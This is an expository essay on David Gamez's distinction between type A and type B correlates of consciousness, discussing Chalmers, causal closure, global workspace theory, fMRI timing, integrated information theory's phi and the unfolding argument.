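# Type A and Type B Correlates of Consciousness, and What a Perfect Correlation Would Show

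## How experiments look for the physical correlates of consciousness

A physical correlate of consciousness is a physical feature, usually of a brain, that is present when a person has a certain experience and absent when they do not. Proposals have ranged from rhythmic activity in the cortex at about 40 cycles a second to a few small nuclei in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. A wider question is whether knowing exactly which brain features go with an experience would let us tell which other systems have it, such as patients who cannot speak, infants, animals or computers.

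In *The measurement of consciousness* (2014), David Gamez, then at the University of Sussex, divided correlates into those that can cause a person's reports about experience (type A) and those that cannot (type B). In *Definitions, Assumptions, Lemmas and Constraints*, the appendix to his 2018 book, he added that if a set of physical features correlates 100 percent with a conscious state, every brain containing that set is conscious. Both claims depend on his account of how the experiments work and on what he thinks scientists must assume before running them.

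Gamez uses "consciousness" to mean the stream of experience that starts when we wake and stops in deep sleep. A conscious state is one experience at one moment, such as seeing a red square. That is different from being conscious at all, and the philosopher David Chalmers warned in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000) that the two may have quite different correlates. For example, the thalamus might matter most for being awake and aware, and the cortex for what one is aware of.

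### A basic experiment

Experimenters measure the subject's brain, collect the subject's reports of what they experience, and look for physical features that come and go with the reported experience. In everyday conditions, this rules out few features. When someone looks at a red square, the retina responds, then the early visual cortex, then later visual areas, and all of these responses correlate with seeing the square. Experimenters therefore look for situations in which the input stays the same but the experience changes.

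In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture. People usually see one picture for a while and then the other, with occasional patches of both, even though the pictures stay the same. Chalmers's main example is a series of rivalry experiments on monkeys by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues. They trained the monkeys to press a different bar for each of two images, such as horizontal and vertical stripes. Then they showed one image to each eye, let the monkey signal which it saw, and recorded from single neurons.

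In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, many "vertical" cells kept firing while the monkey signalled horizontal, so they were following the stimulus rather than the monkey's report. In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, almost all the relevant horizontal cells fired and almost none of the vertical ones did, and the pattern reversed when the monkey signalled vertical. Chalmers took these results as a reason to doubt that the primary visual cortex holds the correlate of visual experience, and to treat the inferior temporal cortex as the earliest likely place for it. He was cautious about concluding more, because a true correlate has to track experience in every normal situation and an experiment covers only a few.

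### What counts as a correlate

Chalmers defines a neural correlate as a minimal neural system whose states map onto conscious states, so that a given state of the system is sufficient, under certain conditions, for the matching conscious state. "Sufficient" means that whenever the brain state occurs under those conditions, the experience occurs. "Minimal" means that no part of the system can be removed without losing that sufficiency. Without this requirement, the whole brain would count as a correlate of pain, for example, and we would learn little from that.

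Chalmers requires the correlation to hold only in a normally functioning brain, because almost nobody believes that an inferior temporal cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would go on seeing stripes. The brain may receive any input, however odd, and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation. He excludes brains with lesions, since damage can change the architecture the system needs to function. A correlate defined this way is a "core" correlate, which relies on the rest of the brain as background. A "total" correlate would be far larger, because it would include everything physically required for the experience.

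Gamez defines a correlate as a minimal set of features that is present when the conscious state is present and absent when the state is absent. The 2018 book calls this a "CC set", though "correlate set" is a plainer name. He considers more than neurons. The features could be firing patterns, synchronised activity, electromagnetic waves, quantum events, or something in the blood or in the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

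Gamez leaves the words "necessary" and "sufficient" out of his definition because he thinks they imply that the brain causes consciousness, and he wants to claim only a correlation. His definition still implies both conditions. It requires the set to be absent whenever the experience is absent, so wherever we find the set we also find the experience, which makes the set sufficient. It also requires the set to be present whenever the experience is present, so the experience never occurs without the set, which makes the set necessary. Chalmers requires only that the set be sufficient for the experience.

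Chalmers left necessity out of his definition on purpose. Suppose the brain has two systems, and a certain state of either one is enough for pain, but the two are not always active together. Chalmers thinks we would want to call both states correlates of pain, though neither is necessary. On Gamez's definition neither qualifies, because each is absent during some pains. Gamez could reply that the two pains must feel slightly different, or that the real correlate is something the two systems share. Either reply is a prediction about the brain that could be wrong, and in *Endnotes*, the notes to the 2018 book, Gamez grants that his discussion assumes one correlate set for each conscious state.

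Necessity is also harder to establish than sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) describes testing sufficiency by producing the brain state to see whether the experience arises, and testing necessity by removing the state to see whether the experience goes. But brains rewire after injury, and several areas may be able to do the same job. Birds, octopuses and insects may also be conscious with nervous systems built differently from ours.

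The difference between sufficient and necessary conditions matters a lot when researchers ask whether other systems have an experience. If they know only that a feature is sufficient for the experience, they can infer the experience when the feature is present, but they can't conclude anything when it is missing. To conclude that a patient or an animal lacks the experience, they need a necessary condition.

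The two definitions also differ in scope. Chalmers ties his correlates to normal brains, so he expects them to give only imperfect, suggestive evidence about infants, animals and some coma patients. Gamez sets no such limit. He compares his correlate sets to Chalmers's total correlates and holds that they would still accompany the experience if someone took them out of the brain or built them into a machine. A correlate set may therefore be much bigger than the small brain areas that researchers usually propose. He makes an exception for other physical features that might inhibit consciousness, since a correlate set could occur alongside one without any experience.

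### Reports, and whose reports count

No instrument detects another person's experience directly, so experiments rely on reports. Gamez uses the word "c-report" for any behaviour that scientists take as a report of a person's consciousness. Speech, a button press or a willingness to bet money on what one saw can all serve as c-reports. Some patients who cannot move have answered yes-or-no questions by imagining either a game of tennis or a walk around a house while a scanner recorded which brain areas became active. Lying still and failing to respond also counts as a c-report, because observers take it as a report of no consciousness.

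In *The Measurement of Consciousness*, a 2018 book chapter with the same title as the paper, Gamez compares inferring experiences from reports to particle physics, where physicists infer an unseen particle's path from a trail of bubbles. The comparison is fair up to a point, but nobody has a theory of how experiences lead to reports that is equivalent to physicists' well-tested theory of how particles make bubbles.

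C-reports are also crude. Experience changes several times a second, so it changes before the subject can finish describing it. Gamez proposes asking only one simple question per trial. The subject stares at a small cross. A picture then replaces the cross for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to see the picture but too short to move the eyes around it. The subject then answers the question, for instance by pressing a button if there was a red square in the bottom left corner. The experimenter repeats the procedure with a different question each time to build up a description of a single state. This method assumes that the subject returns to the same state on each trial, which Gamez admits is never exactly true.

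Another problem is that reports of consciousness are easy to produce. Gamez prints a thirteen-line chatbot program that answers "Yes" when a user types "Are you conscious?" It also answers yes when the user asks whether it is a kitten. Scientists need a way to decide whose reports to believe, and they cannot get it from an experiment, because any such experiment would itself rely on reports.

Gamez proposes starting with a "platinum standard system", a physical system that researchers simply assume to be conscious some or all of the time. The name comes from the platinum-iridium bar in Paris that once served as the working standard for the metre. People compared other objects with the bar but had no further standard to compare the bar with.

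Gamez's platinum standard is the normally functioning adult human brain, a living brain that doctors would pass as normal and that contains no unusual chemicals. Researchers can add other systems if they are willing to assume more. The monkey experiments, for example, treat a bar press as a report of experience, which assumes that monkeys have experiences. Gamez would admit animals, brain-damaged patients and people under anaesthetic case by case. He is especially wary of the patients, because an injury may have destroyed the ability to report and left the experience intact. In *Are Information Or Data Patterns Correlated With Consciousness*, Gamez (2014) points out that such experiments cannot use a computer as their subject, because people do not generally accept a computer's reports as measurements of consciousness.

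### The assumptions behind the measurement

Gamez's framework has six main assumptions, one of which is that normal adult brains are conscious some of the time. The 2014 paper and the 2018 book number them differently. He adopts them because nobody could measure consciousness without them, and he says that any result about correlates is true only given these assumptions. Chalmers had already made much the same point when he argued that every experiment in the field needs a prior rule for deciding when a subject is conscious, so no experiment can establish that rule.

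The next assumption is that reports co-vary with consciousness, meaning that when a person's experience changes, their report tends to change too. This link is statistical, and Gamez does not say how strong it is. He also does not say that the experience causes the report, for reasons discussed below.

He then assumes that all of a subject's consciousness during an experiment is available for report, even if the subject does not report all of it. Otherwise a brain that seemed unconscious might have had an experience it could not express or remember, and the comparison between conscious and unconscious brains would be worthless. This assumption, the most disputed on the list, excludes panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious, and probably also the proposal that many small separate consciousnesses exist across the brain. Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, a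 published reply to the paper of the same name, objected that the assumption prevents experiments from telling apart certain rival theories on which people experience more detail than they can report.

Gamez's fourth assumption is that consciousness "supervenes" on the physical, which means that there can be no difference in experience without some physical difference. More exactly, he assumes that physically identical correlate sets go with identical conscious states. He needs this to hold only under our actual laws of nature. The assumption sets aside an old puzzle about whether two people who both call a poppy "red" experience the same colour. Each learned the word by looking at red things, so one might experience the colour that the other calls turquoise, and no report would reveal the difference.

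He accepts that if the correlate of some experience were a pattern of electromagnetic waves, and the same pattern happened to occur when somebody dropped a phone, the experience would occur there too. Experiments on human brains can help show which features belong in the correlate set, but it is an assumption that an exact copy of the set brings the same experience somewhere else. A large part of the answer to the question about other systems is therefore assumed before anyone takes a measurement.

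### Cars, trees and causes

The last two assumptions concern causes. Several philosophical theories of causation are about how people use the word "cause". Gamez wants a theory that physicists could apply, so he borrows one from the philosopher Phil Dowe. In this theory, one thing causes a change in another when they interact and exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. Gamez calls this "e-causation", short for empirical causation.

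His example is a car that hits a tree at 5 metres per second and knocks it over. The car transfers energy and momentum to the tree, and one can trace this exchange down to the atoms of the two objects. The car's engine is also hot, and its heat reaches the tree at the same speed in the same collision, so an observer who tracked only the heat could predict when the tree would fall. But the tree receives far too little heat from the engine to topple it, so the engine's temperature does not e-cause the fall, though it could e-cause something else, such as the melting of ice.

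Gamez assumes that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that any change in a physical system's energy, momentum or charge can be traced to physical causes. Reports are physical events, such as vibrations in the air or movements of a finger, so they have physical causes too. To e-cause a report, an experience would have to pass energy or charge to a neuron and help push it over its firing threshold. Given causal closure, the experience could do this only if it were itself physical. Many philosophers believe that experiences are physical, but Gamez does not want the measurements to depend on whether they are right.

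So his final assumption is that the correlates cause the reports. Light from the red square sets off a chain of unconscious processing that produces the correlate set. The correlate set then starts a second chain that ends in the word "red" or a pressed button. The experience accompanies the correlate set, so the report carries information about the experience even if the experience itself causes nothing. The 2018 version adds that only some parts or aspects of the set need to cause the report. The division into two types comes from this assumption, since something we measure might reliably track experience without helping to produce the report, just as the engine's heat plays no part in felling the tree.

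E-causation is hard to measure inside a brain, so Gamez allows a weaker substitute, a statistical test of whether activity in one place helps to predict later activity in another. But if signals from a third area reach one place before the other, the place reached first will seem to drive the other even when it does not.

The scheme needs a workable theory of physical causation, though not necessarily Dowe's. Evidence about timing could also count against it, a risk that the other assumptions mostly avoid. Benjamin Libet's disputed experiments suggested that the brain begins to prepare a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it. If speech worked the same way, preparation for a report might begin before the correlate of the reported experience occurred, and a cause cannot come after its effect. Gamez proposes to measure the order of events directly. He writes that researchers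 should reject the framework if they can find no correlate that comes early enough to cause the reports.

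## Two clear cases: a neural workspace and a brain-scan pattern

Reports are physical events, so in a causally closed world they need physical causes, and Gamez assumes that the correlates supply them. Some philosophers argue that the experience also causes the report, which then has two complete causes, one mental and one physical. Gamez thinks that this and the other proposed solutions have problems, and his assumption lets him avoid choosing between them.

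Gamez still has to explain how a chain of physical events could produce a true description of an experience. For colours, he gives a simple account of learning. Light of a certain frequency activates some structure in a child's brain while an adult says "red", and the brain comes to associate that activation with the word. Later, similar light activates the structure again and the association produces the word. The word "consciousness" is harder to explain, because nobody can point to consciousness. Gamez treats it as an abstract concept that people pick up in different ways. He adds that experimenters might never need their subjects to use the word, since a subject can report a red hat without it.

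### From light to speech

A diagram in the 2014 paper begins with sensory stages, the unconscious steps that carry information inwards from the eyes, up to and possibly including the primary visual cortex. These lead to the correlate, which might include later visual areas such as MT/V5 (which responds to motion). The correlate then starts a series of reporting stages that end in speech or a button press. In a dream, the correlate could occur without the sensory stages.

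The diagram also has structures off this main path. Some help the correlate occur. For example, the reticular activating system, a network in the brainstem, may supply background activity that brings other neurons close enough to their threshold to fire. Other structures are consequences of the correlate, such as the processes that store a memory of the picture, or by-products of making the report. All of these may come and go with the experience, and Gamez holds that none of them e-causes the report. That is doubtful for the reticular system, because its activity helps fire the neurons that start the reporting chain.

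Real brains are less orderly than the diagram because many areas send signals back to the areas that drive them. Gamez accepts that this will make the stages extremely difficult to separate.

### The two definitions

A type A correlate is a physical structure that fits Gamez's definition of a correlate and can e-cause c-reports. A type B correlate is a measurement of the physical system that correlates with consciousness but has "no plausible mechanism" for e-causing c-reports. Gamez classifies a feature by asking whether it and the smaller physical events that make it up can count as e-causes of these reports.

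The definitions are not quite parallel, since one is about structures and the other is about measurements. Taken literally, they would make almost every measurement type B, because the number on an electrode's display does not cause the subject's report, even if the voltage it represents does. A more sensible test is whether the feature that the instrument measures can cause the report.

These labels are unrelated to Chalmers's "type-A" and "type-B" materialism, which differ over whether a full physical account of the brain would still leave a gap in our understanding of experience.

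### A workspace made of neurons

Gamez's clear example of a type A correlate is a global workspace built from spiking neurons. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and in parallel. On his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes, so that speech, memory and planning can use it. Described like this, the workspace is a function, something the brain does, and it isn't obvious how a function could pass energy to anything.

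In a brain, though, neurons carry out the function. When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts about 2 milliseconds. The pulse travels to the neuron's junctions with other cells, where it releases chemicals. The chemicals open channels in the next cell, and charged particles flow in. If enough charge enters, that cell reaches its threshold and fires too.

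Suppose "red square" has entered the workspace. The neurons that hold it fire and bring neurons in the speech areas to their firing thresholds. Those neurons then drive the nerves of the larynx. Gamez describes each step as neurons passing conserved quantities to other neurons. As with the car and the tree, the large-scale event consists of many small exchanges, so the workspace counts as a cause of the report.

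Even in a working neural workspace, it could be unclear which feature is the correlate. If the neurons fired in synchrony at 40 cycles a second, the correlate might be the workspace's function, some biological property of the neurons, the electromagnetic waves this synchrony produces, or all of these together. Each would have to be checked separately. The waves, for example, would be type A only if they could change the neurons' firing enough to affect a report.

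### A blood-flow pattern that arrives too late

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the balance between oxygenated and deoxygenated blood. Firing neurons use up oxygen, and fresh blood flows in to replace it, so researchers can infer where the brain was active. The signal peaks several seconds after the neurons fire.

Gamez's clear example of a type B correlate is a hypothetical fMRI pattern that appears whenever a subject sees a red square and at no other time. If the subject presses a button within a second of seeing the square, the blood signal peaks a few seconds later. The peak therefore cannot have caused the button press, however well it predicts what the subject saw.

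Blood supplies the oxygen that neurons need, and Gamez grants that oxygen could indirectly cause a neuron to fire. In *Physical Theories of Consciousness*, a chapter of the 2018 book, he allows that blood-flow patterns could belong to a correlate set if they occurred on the right time scale. He excludes the fMRI signal because of its timing, so the example depends on how quickly the subject responds. If the experimenter asked for the button press after ten seconds, the signal would peak before the press. Researchers would then have to show that the press depended on neurons that had retained the answer and not on the blood.

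The fMRI pattern probably also fails Gamez's full definition of a correlate. That definition allows only a minimal set of structures, and preventing the late rush of blood after a single experience would presumably not change the experience. Gamez introduces type B correlates as structures that might meet the full definition and still be unable to cause reports, but his clear example seems to be a correlate only in the looser, statistical sense.

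### Why a sign of experience cannot be the experience

Gamez regards type B correlates as indirect ways of detecting type A ones. The fMRI pattern predicts the experience because the same neural activity leads to both the report and the change in the blood, by separate routes. The prediction is therefore only as reliable as the link between neurons and blood. If a drug or a damaged vessel stopped the blood from responding, the pattern could disappear while the experience continued.

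He denies that consciousness could be identical with a type B correlate, because consciousness would then contribute nothing to our reports of it. If seeing red is a pattern of neural activity, then seeing red causes the word "red", because the neural activity causes it. But if seeing red were the late blood change, the subject would say "red" before seeing red, so seeing red could not cause the word.

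This argument works well against the blood signal but less well against a type B feature that occurs at the same moment as the neural activity. Suppose that the workspace neurons always produce a faint field, too weak to affect any neuron, and that the experience is identical with this field. The subject's reports would still vary with the experience, because the same neurons would produce both. Gamez's framework already allows that an experience might cause nothing and still be measured through reports. A shared cause would satisfy his assumption that reports co-vary with experience, so he can exclude the field only by assuming separately that correlates cause reports. People who believe that we say "it hurts" because it hurts will want that separate assumption. Epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have no effects, reject that belief and so have less reason to accept the assumption.

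### From a type of correlate to a requirement

The 2014 paper concluded that its framework was incompatible with type B theories of consciousness. In *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, another chapter of the 2018 book, Gamez made this incompatibility formal through one of four constraints on correlate sets. The features in a set must not depend on an observer. They must be intrinsic, which rules out properties such as a neuron's distance from the North Pole. The set must correlate 100 percent with the conscious state, and it must e-cause c-reports during experiments. Gamez says that a set that breaks any of these constraints cannot be a correlate of a conscious state. He writes in the book's endnotes that type A correlates are compatible with the causal constraint and type B correlates are not. So what he called a type B correlate in 2014 no longer counts as a correlate, though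 it may still be a useful measurement.

The causal constraint applies to the set as a whole. Gamez gives the example of a set made up of a neuron firing pattern and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If this were a correlate set, the experience would occur only when the pattern occurred in neurons surrounded by blood. The haemoglobin would not have to cause the report, because the firing pattern would.

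This makes the constraint easier to meet than it first seems. If someone added the late blood change to a firing pattern that causes reports, the enlarged set could still cause them. Only the requirement that the set be minimal would exclude the blood change. To apply that requirement, researchers would have to show that the experience stays the same without the blood change, which is hard to do in a healthy brain.

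Gamez also applies the constraint to a more speculative idea, that consciousness correlates with some undiscovered particle or other unknown material. A material with no causal powers could not cause reports, and no instrument could detect it, so he discards it. A particle that weakly influenced reports would satisfy the constraint, but he sees no pressing need for one, because most scientists believe the brain's known physical properties can explain the neural firing that leads to speech.

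### Type and strength are separate

Whether a feature can cause reports doesn't depend on how closely it correlates with an experience. Suppose a subject looks at 100 brief displays and sees a red square in 50 of them. An fMRI pattern occurs during all 50 and none of the others, so it correlates perfectly with the experience, but it is still type B. A firing pattern in a visual area occurs during only 40 of the 50, and also during 10 displays in which the subject saw no square. This firing pattern sends signals towards the speech areas, so it can cause reports, even though it predicts the experience less accurately than the fMRI pattern does.

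In his 2018 book, Gamez lists perfect correlation and the power to cause reports as separate constraints, but he holds the second more firmly. He allows in the endnotes that some correlate sets might turn out to be only 60 percent correlated with conscious states, and he leaves that question to experiment. He makes no similar allowance for sets that cannot cause reports.

The strength of the causal link can also vary. Gamez assumes only that the correlate contributes at least somewhat to the report. Its contribution could be very weak, with unconscious areas of the brain producing most of the report, and researchers would then need more experiments to find the correlate.

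The type of a correlate may not matter much for predicting what healthy adults experience, and researchers can use whichever feature predicts best. The type matters for systems in which the usual links may not hold. A computer has no blood, so it would lack an fMRI pattern whether or not it was conscious.

### What "can cause" means

Gamez's wording leaves open whether a type A correlate must cause reports or only be able to. His 2014 definition requires only that the structure "can" e-cause c-reports, but in the next sentence he writes that it "actually" does. His 2018 book requires correlate sets to cause reports during experiments, but its chapter on physical theories requires only that a set be capable of causing them. If a type A correlate had to cause a report every time, the workspace would stop being one whenever the subject had an experience and didn't report it. Gamez assumes that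 experiences in an experiment are available for report even when the subject does not report them, so "can" fits his framework better.

A reasonable reading of "can" is that a type A feature must be able to cause a report of the very experience it accompanies, by a route that exists inside a normal brain. Without these limits, the fMRI pattern might count as type A in two ways that it shouldn't. A subject could watch a live display of their own scan and say "now" when a certain pattern appears, in which case the blood change causes a report through the scanner, the screen and the subject's eyes. Blood flow also affects how well neurons work afterwards, so it may influence later reports about other things. Even with these limits, classifying a feature as type B is provisional, because researchers might discover a mechanism nobody had thought plausible.

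The test is also easy to pass, since the sensory stages help to cause reports and the nerves of the larynx cause them more directly than any workspace does. It can therefore rule out a candidate that can't cause reports, but it can't show which of the remaining candidates is the correlate.

### Causes that remove a block

The distinction also depends on whether e-causation is a good account of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* says the main task of such theories is to separate causal processes, such as a moving billiard ball, from pseudo processes, such as a moving shadow. Conserved quantities do this well, because the ball has momentum and the shadow has none.

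Theories that rely only on physical connections suit other cases less well. If someone pulls out the pin that holds back a compressed spring, the spring flies out. The pull seems to cause the movement, but the energy was already in the spring. In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2022, first printed in 2000) argued that this is a real type of causation in which no physical connection joins cause and effect. He thought a theory could handle it only by referring to the conditions under which effects occur, whether or not the theory also referred to physical connections.

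Brains often start a process by removing what blocks it. In the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement, some neurons fire steadily and inhibit the circuits for action, which means they hold those circuits back from firing. When other cells silence these inhibitory neurons, the movement can go ahead. If a workspace produced a button press this way, its energy would go no further than the inhibitory neurons, and the energy for the press would come from elsewhere. On a strict reading of e-causation, the workspace would not have caused the press, so Gamez's clearest type A correlate would fail the test for type A.

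Even ordinary excitation raises the problem. When one neuron excites another, most of the charge that enters the second cell comes from the surrounding fluid. The first neuron's chemicals only open the channels, which is rather like pulling out the pin. The charge does not pass from neuron to neuron the way the car's momentum passes to the tree, although a defender of e-causation can point out that the chemicals touch the channels and exchange some energy with them.

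Dowe, whose theory Gamez borrows, calls removing a block "quasi-causation" rather than genuine causation. Gamez could decide that quasi-causation is enough for type A, since he is willing to replace Dowe's theory with an improved one. In *Causation and Misconnections*, Dowe (2004) defends the theory as giving a sufficient condition for causation. If the condition is only sufficient, an exchange of energy can show that a feature causes reports, but we can't conclude from the lack of an exchange that it doesn't, which is the inference needed to classify it as type B. This problem doesn't affect the fMRI example, which relies only on the principle that a cause cannot come after its effect.

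Dowe's paper addresses the opposite complaint, that two things can exchange a conserved quantity without one causing the relevant change in the other. Gamez's car example raises this problem. When he dismisses the engine's heat as too slight to fell the tree, he is judging whether the heat made a difference to the fall, and the exchange alone does not settle that. Similar judgments would arise constantly in a brain, where every active cell gives off some heat.

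Philosophers also disagree about the physics. Lupher (2009), in *A physical critique of physical causation*, argued that some conserved quantities cannot be used to identify causal interactions, and that the theory leaves out static interactions. Kistler (2021), in *Physics' Contribution to Causation*, defended a role for conserved quantities but reported that most philosophers of physics want to eliminate causation altogether. Gamez concedes that if every theory of this kind failed, scientists might have to give up on explaining how consciousness and the physical world are causally related.

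### Testing causes by intervention

An interventionist account, such as the philosopher James Woodward's, doesn't require tracing energy. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant factors fixed, would change the second. If researchers silenced the workspace neurons and the subject stopped reporting the square, the workspace would count as a cause of the report. Preventing the late blood response would not change the report, because the subject would already have pressed the button, so the blood response would not count as a cause. Removing a block would count, because the subject would not have pressed the button with the block in place. These results match Gamez's verdicts on both of his clear cases, and the account handles inhibition better than his does.

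But it would undercut his reason for leaving experience itself out of the causal chain. Kroedel argues that mental states can have physical effects if making a difference is enough for causation. The argument is straightforward if mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, can also use it if they give a special status to the laws linking mind and brain. An experience could then be a cause without supplying any energy, so the closure of the physical world in Gamez's sense would not rule it out. Researchers could still divide features into those that affect reports and those that do not.

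Relying on reports also raises a worry that a better theory of causation would not answer. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, argued that this reliance has biased the search for correlates, and he made the global workspace theory his main target. If scientists identify experiences only through reports, they may mistake brain activity involved in reporting for a correlate of the experience. Gamez's constraint goes further by requiring a correlate to play a causal role in reports, so a feature that always accompanied an experience but never influenced a report could not qualify.

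Gamez can reply that nobody could measure consciousness without an assumption like this. That is a reason to adopt the constraint in experiments, but it doesn't show that the constraint is true of consciousness. A workspace meets the constraint easily because its function is to make information available to processes such as speech, and it would do so whether or not it was the correlate of experience.

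## A disputed case: integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. Unlike workspace theory, it ties consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, whether or not the system can report anything. Tononi wrote in 2008 that a mechanism able to generate integrated information will be conscious "independent of its ability to report" (quoted in Gamez's *Information Theories of Consciousness*, another chapter of his 2018 book). This independence from report makes it hard to say whether the theory's central quantity is type A or type B.

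### What phi measures

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that, on this theory, consciousness requires a group of elements, such as neurons or logic gates, that physically affect one another. Tononi uses a quantity called phi to measure how far such a group works as a whole. Roughly, one works out how much the group's present state reveals about its own previous and next states, then cuts the group into parts at its weakest point and repeats the calculation. Phi is the amount of information lost because of the cut.

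Many overlapping groups in a brain have some phi, but Tononi identifies consciousness only with the integrated information of the group that has the most. The size of phi gives the level of consciousness, while the detailed pattern of causes and effects gives its content.

Signals in a feedforward network travel only from input to output, so later elements never affect earlier ones. The network has no return connections, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and phi is zero. A network needs feedback loops (recurrent connections) to have any phi.

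Tononi's group accepts that phi can differ between systems that do the same job. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small electronic systems that could each run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight valid coins. They behave identically and step through the same sequence of overall states, but their wiring differs. Taken as wholes, two of them have the same phi, but the causal relations inside one add up to much less than those inside the other. If the theory is right, these two have different experiences, however slight those experiences are.

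### Why Gamez doubts that phi can cause a report

In his 2014 paper, Gamez discusses phi alongside two similar measures. Causal density, which Anil Seth and colleagues proposed, measures how much the elements of a network influence one another. Liveliness, which Gamez studied with Igor Aleksander, also measures causal activity within a network. Gamez thinks both plausibly correspond to the rate at which the neurons in an area exchange conserved quantities such as charge. But the amount of exchange inside an area can vary independently of the area's effects on other areas. He therefore doubts that causal density or liveliness can e-cause reports, and he finds it unclear how high integration could do so either. He calls these measures "more ambiguous" examples of type B correlates than the fMRI pattern.

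High phi is neither sufficient nor necessary for a report. Suppose researchers could block the fibres leaving a visual area without disturbing the loops inside it. The neurons would go on driving one another, so phi in that area would stay roughly the same, but no signal would reach the speech areas. Conversely, neurons that had no effect on one another could each send a strong signal to the speech areas and produce a report, even though their phi as a group would be zero.

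Blocking the fibres that leave a workspace would also prevent reports, but the workspace would then no longer make information available, so it would no longer be a workspace. The isolated visual area, however, still has its phi. Gamez is right that phi does not explain why a report occurs, but this doesn't show that neurons with high phi can't cause one, since their outgoing fibres are intact in a normal brain.

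He also objects that the theory associates some consciousness with all integrated information. Counting only the group with the most phi excludes overlapping groups, but a separate cluster of neurons elsewhere in the brain could have its own peak in phi. This would conflict with his assumption that all of a subject's consciousness during an experiment is available for report.

### Patterns that depend on a reader

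The 2018 book contains a more general argument against linking consciousness to information. Gamez lists 24 voltages from a computer's memory. If he counts anything above 0.75 volts as 1 and anything below as 0, the standard code for letters gives the word "red". With a threshold of 0.55 volts and a different code, the same voltages give "blue". The computer goes through the same physical states whichever reading he chooses, so he concludes that the information does not cause anything the computer does.

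A supporter of an information theory could answer that the material holding the information has causal powers. Gamez replies that the same material would then hold every message anyone could read from it, including contradictory ones, and that they could not plausibly all cause the next state.

This argument is stronger against coded messages than against phi. Phi depends on which circuits switch which others, and changing the code for letters does not change that. But calculating phi still requires deciding what to treat as an element, and whether to work with molecules, neurons or whole areas. Tononi proposes trying every level and using the one where phi is highest. Gamez thinks that there are infinitely many possible readings and that no experiment could check them all.

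Gamez does offer a way to keep the mathematics. If the theory specifies a material, it becomes a claim about a physical pattern, such as a pattern of neuron firing that Tononi's method picks out. In the book's endnotes, Gamez suggests the same treatment for liveliness, causal density and the perturbational complexity index, which researchers calculate from the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. This sort of correlate set can cause reports, as a neural workspace can. But the same pattern in silicon would no longer count, so Tononi would have to give up his claim that the material makes no difference.

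### One output from two networks

Phi can also vary when a system's output stays the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an example with four units, each in state +1 or −1. At every step, each unit multiplies the states of the other three to get its own next state. The units follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 percent of the time, and otherwise take the opposite state. The experimenter sets the state of unit 1 as the input and reads unit 1 again two steps later as the output.

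Without errors, the final state of unit 1 is the product of the states of units 2, 3 and 4 one step earlier. Each of those was a product that included the original state of unit 1. In the full product, the original state of unit 1 appears three times and every other original state twice. A state multiplied by itself is +1, so the pairs cancel and the output equals the input.

To include the errors, one multiplies by a further +1 or −1 for each of the four units, depending on whether it followed the rule. The average of this combined error term is

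(2 × 0.78 − 1) × (2 × 0.80 − 1) × (2 × 0.83 − 1) × (2 × 0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.155,

so the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155) ÷ 2, or about 57.8 percent.

The second network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each with a reliability of about 69.7 percent. The final state matches the input if both copies are correct or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², again about 57.8 percent. Anyone who set the input and recorded the output two steps later would find the same statistics in both networks. Yet phi is 0.28 bits in the first network, which has feedback, and zero in the chain.

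This match covers one input and one output at one delay. To imitate a recurrent network over a longer period, an engineer can build a layer of units for every time step, with each layer computing the next state from the one before it. No signal returns to an earlier layer, so the result is feedforward. This method, called "unfolding", works for any fixed length of time. It usually takes many more units, but phi can't simply be a measure of how efficiently a network does its job, because *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward versions with exactly as many states as the originals.

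### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this fact against every theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, a particular way in which elements act on one another. Their targets included IIT and Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which visual experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

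The argument starts from the premise that experiments on consciousness rely on subjective reports. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse also holds. Two such networks will therefore produce the same results in any experiment that does not look inside them. Researchers also cannot assume at the outset that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to discover the brain basis of consciousness.

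A supporter of IIT can then accept that the feedforward network might be conscious, in which case her theory is false. Or she can insist that it is unconscious, but no experimental result supports this claim, and her only reason for it is the theory itself.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent areas that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the old tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. According to IIT, the implant has changed or ended her experience of sound, and nothing she says or does could reveal this. Stimulating her brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses would not reveal it either, because the argument treats the stimulation as another input.

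An engineer can also raise phi without changing the output by inserting a device with very high phi into a feedforward network, then adding feedforward layers that undo the device's changes to the signal. If the device had the causal structure that IIT assigns to the smell of ham, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was smelling ham.

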